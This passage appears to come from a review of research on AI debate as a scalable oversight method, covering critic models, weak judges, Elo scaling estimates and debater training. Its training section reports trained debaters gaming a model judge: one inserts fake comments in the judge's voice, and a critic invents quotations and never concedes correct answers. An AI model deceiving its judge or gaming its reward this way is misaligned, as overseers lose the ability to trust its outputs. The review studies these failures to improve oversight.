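Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but this is an easier test because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it believed. On tasks without hidden information, it chose correctly 84% of the time. When it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than in a consultancy, although they were also somewhat more likely to reject a correct choice. Catching wrong choices would matter in training, because a judge who accepts wrong answers teaches the model to keep giving them.

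In the complexity proofs, extra statements let the judge decide harder problems, but cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference in these experiments. The questions may not have needed three rounds, or the debaters may not have known how to use the extra ones. Kenton and colleagues think the number of rounds could matter if debaters are trained to win.

They also point out that companies train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. They suggest training the judges for the task.

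### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports tests of newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and a weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic. Neither copy has to defend an answer it considers false, and the judge can see the whole problem.

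The researchers, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

They also checked samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had verified the solution or had only summarised what the debaters said:

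| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Verdicts with verification, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
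| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was hardly better than the judge or slightly worse, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Gpt-oss-20B was less careful with a critic because it treated the critic's objection as another opinion to report, whereas in the theory an objection shows the judge where to look.

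The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems, so the critic's independent check seems to matter more than the extra text.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals at least 94% of the time.

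The evidence for the two conditions is limited because there were only five pairs, and in each pair the conditions either both held or both failed. The first result in the table also depends on the instructions to the judge. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14 points to about 7, though it remained significant.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. The solve rates don't show where that level is, because the judges worked on tasks of different difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems, which were much easier, and did not benefit.

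Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the strongest models in early 2026, although newer models have since overtaken them. The successful judges were also almost exactly as accurate as their critics. This is good if the critic is reliable, but these critics hadn't been trained to win by misleading the judge.

### When agreement works better than argument

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts could try to settle it themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with debate. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers, one of them correct.

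In the debates, each model had to keep defending its first answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the premise or step that caused them to disagree, and either could adopt the other's answer. Both formats allowed up to five turns, and then a weaker model chose an answer.

One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges in the main experiment were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Their average accuracy was as follows:

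| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two experts was right each time, so guessing between their answers would be correct 50% of the time. Debate was no better than guessing for these judges, and reading the two arguments separately helped them more.

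The results depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges. Adding GPT-4 as a judge allowed the researchers to test two stronger groups, and for these debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn something useful from a conflict that only confuses weaker ones.

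But disagreement resolution leaves the judge little to decide. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 such cases. The 62.1% figure therefore mostly measures how often the experts agree on the correct answer. Always choosing the more accurate expert's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were.

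The experts can also agree on the wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on wrong answers so often that the judges were right less than 40% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues assume the experts are trying to find the truth, and say dishonest models would undermine both methods. But a debate's zero-sum scoring at least gives each model a reason to expose the other's dishonesty. Models that are both trying to reach agreement have no such reason. Seeking agreement could help a judge use honest advisers, but it doesn't test whether they are honest.

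The models in this study are also well behind the strongest ones now, including newer versions from the same developers.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to estimate how oversight changes as the supervised model becomes stronger. They give each model one rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater. If *J* is the judge's rating in the game and *D* is the debaters' rating, the probability that the judge succeeds is

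1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the judge succeeds half the time. A judge who is 400 points behind succeeds about 9% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, not much better at defeating a judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, because the opposing debater grows stronger too. They found a similar pattern on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, more capable models had little advantage in either role.

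They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models supervised stronger ones in a chain, with each newly trusted model supervising the next. When the final model was 400 points ahead of the first judge in general ability, oversight through debate succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time. Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, was the next best of the four games they tested, at 13.5%. All four rates fell as the gap grew.

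Debate did much better than the alternatives but still failed almost half the time. The estimate assumes that the measured trends continue and that debaters oppose each other instead of working together to deceive the judge. The models in the experiments included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the trends come from systems much weaker than the best ones today.

### Training debaters against a model judge

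In the experiments described so far, the debaters followed instructions but had not been trained to persuade the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to show that this training could make a model judge more accurate, in debates about a text the judge could not see.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's maths experiments, reported in August 2026, were a more demanding test because nothing was hidden from the judge. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both Alice and her critic, Bob. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether Alice's final answer was correct and stayed fixed during training. Both were smaller models from 2025, much less capable than today's strongest.

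If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They also trained one model on the correct answers to show what a perfect source of rewards could achieve:

| Source of Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
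| The judge, with Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob's criticism thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a fallible judge. The difference of about two percentage points is small and comes from three training runs without Bob and four with him. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without known answers, developers can't tell when to stop training before a model starts to get worse.

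Without Bob, one of Alice's tricks was to insert comments into her solutions as if the judge or Bob had written them. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An algorithm that checked the solution would ignore a sentence such as "The judge is convinced".

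Alice learned to fool the judge on new problems more easily than she learned to solve them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest this is because the judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while each problem may need different mathematics. Because the judge's errors are systematic, asking it for eight verdicts doesn't remove them.

### Bob can exploit the judge too

When Bob was present, Alice stopped using these tricks. Bob often pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in the question. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he almost never conceded, because he received more reward when Alice lost.

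In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but it can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debaters will probably learn to exploit current judges unless designers restrict the debaters in some way.

They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and also found that training made solutions more accurate while the critic learned to exploit a weak judge.

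Brown-Cohen and Kenton then weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob now often bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easy to persuade. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, accuracy with the weaker judge rose to almost the same level as with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

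The normal judge did not benefit from a rebuttal. This may explain why extra rounds made little difference in earlier studies, where debaters had not learned to bluff. A second round is more useful when the first contains a lie the judge would otherwise believe.

In the theory, knowing where the flaw is should be enough to win. Another experiment tested whether the truth is easy to explain to a model judge, training Bob on solutions whose correctness the researchers knew. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones well when he was rewarded for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too unwilling to change its mind.

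Dividing solutions into short numbered steps did not help either. In training without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The format may have made the problems harder for her to solve, so this doesn't show that small steps are hard to judge.

The task also differed from the end of a recursive debate, where the judge only has to check one disputed step. Here, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, even if her reasoning was wrong. After Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer happened to be correct.

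### Would a stronger judge be enough?

More capable models generally judge debates better. In the 2024 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more accurate than the weaker judges, and Engels and colleagues found that judging skill mostly rose with general ability. Jiang and colleagues found that debate overtook disagreement resolution once the judge was strong enough.

A low average error rate isn't enough for the theory, though. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained with stronger judges, which reason before giving a verdict, can still learn to score highly by producing misleading outputs.

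A stronger judge also helps less if the debaters improve at the same rate. Although Bob will have more ways to explain a mistake, a dishonest debater will also have more ways to hide it. If the judge becomes as capable as the debaters, a debate may be unnecessary, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A stronger model is therefore closer to the theory's judge, but none of these experiments shows that a model can be reliable enough. Testing this would require debaters trained for a long time to find the judge's mistakes. Testing the judge separately on leaf questions would also help, as it would with human judges.

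### Do results from model judges apply to people?

Khan and colleagues found that debate about a story hidden from the judges helped both human and model judges, which suggests that some results carry over between people and models. But when Carro and colleagues gave people and models the same debates about science and technology, people became more accurate while some weaker models became less accurate.

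People and models may also fall for different tricks. A person would probably notice if Alice wrote a comment in the judge's name, but might be more vulnerable than a model to flattery or tiredness. Long arguments could mislead both, but for different reasons, so a word limit that works for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may not suit a person.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training. A person supervising a far more capable AI system may misunderstand it in ways that one Gemini model would not misunderstand another. The gap in ability between the judge and Alice was also modest, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, while Alice reached about 75%.

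Kenton and colleagues likewise say it is uncertain whether people could follow and judge a superhuman system's arguments. Their debaters, like those of Khan and colleagues, had already received training that encourages honesty.

Model judges are still useful for finding ways debate can fail, because researchers can run thousands of debates cheaply. They could then test the most successful tricks on people. For example, they could ask people to judge the wrong solutions that fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with and without Bob's criticism, and see whether the same arguments persuade them.
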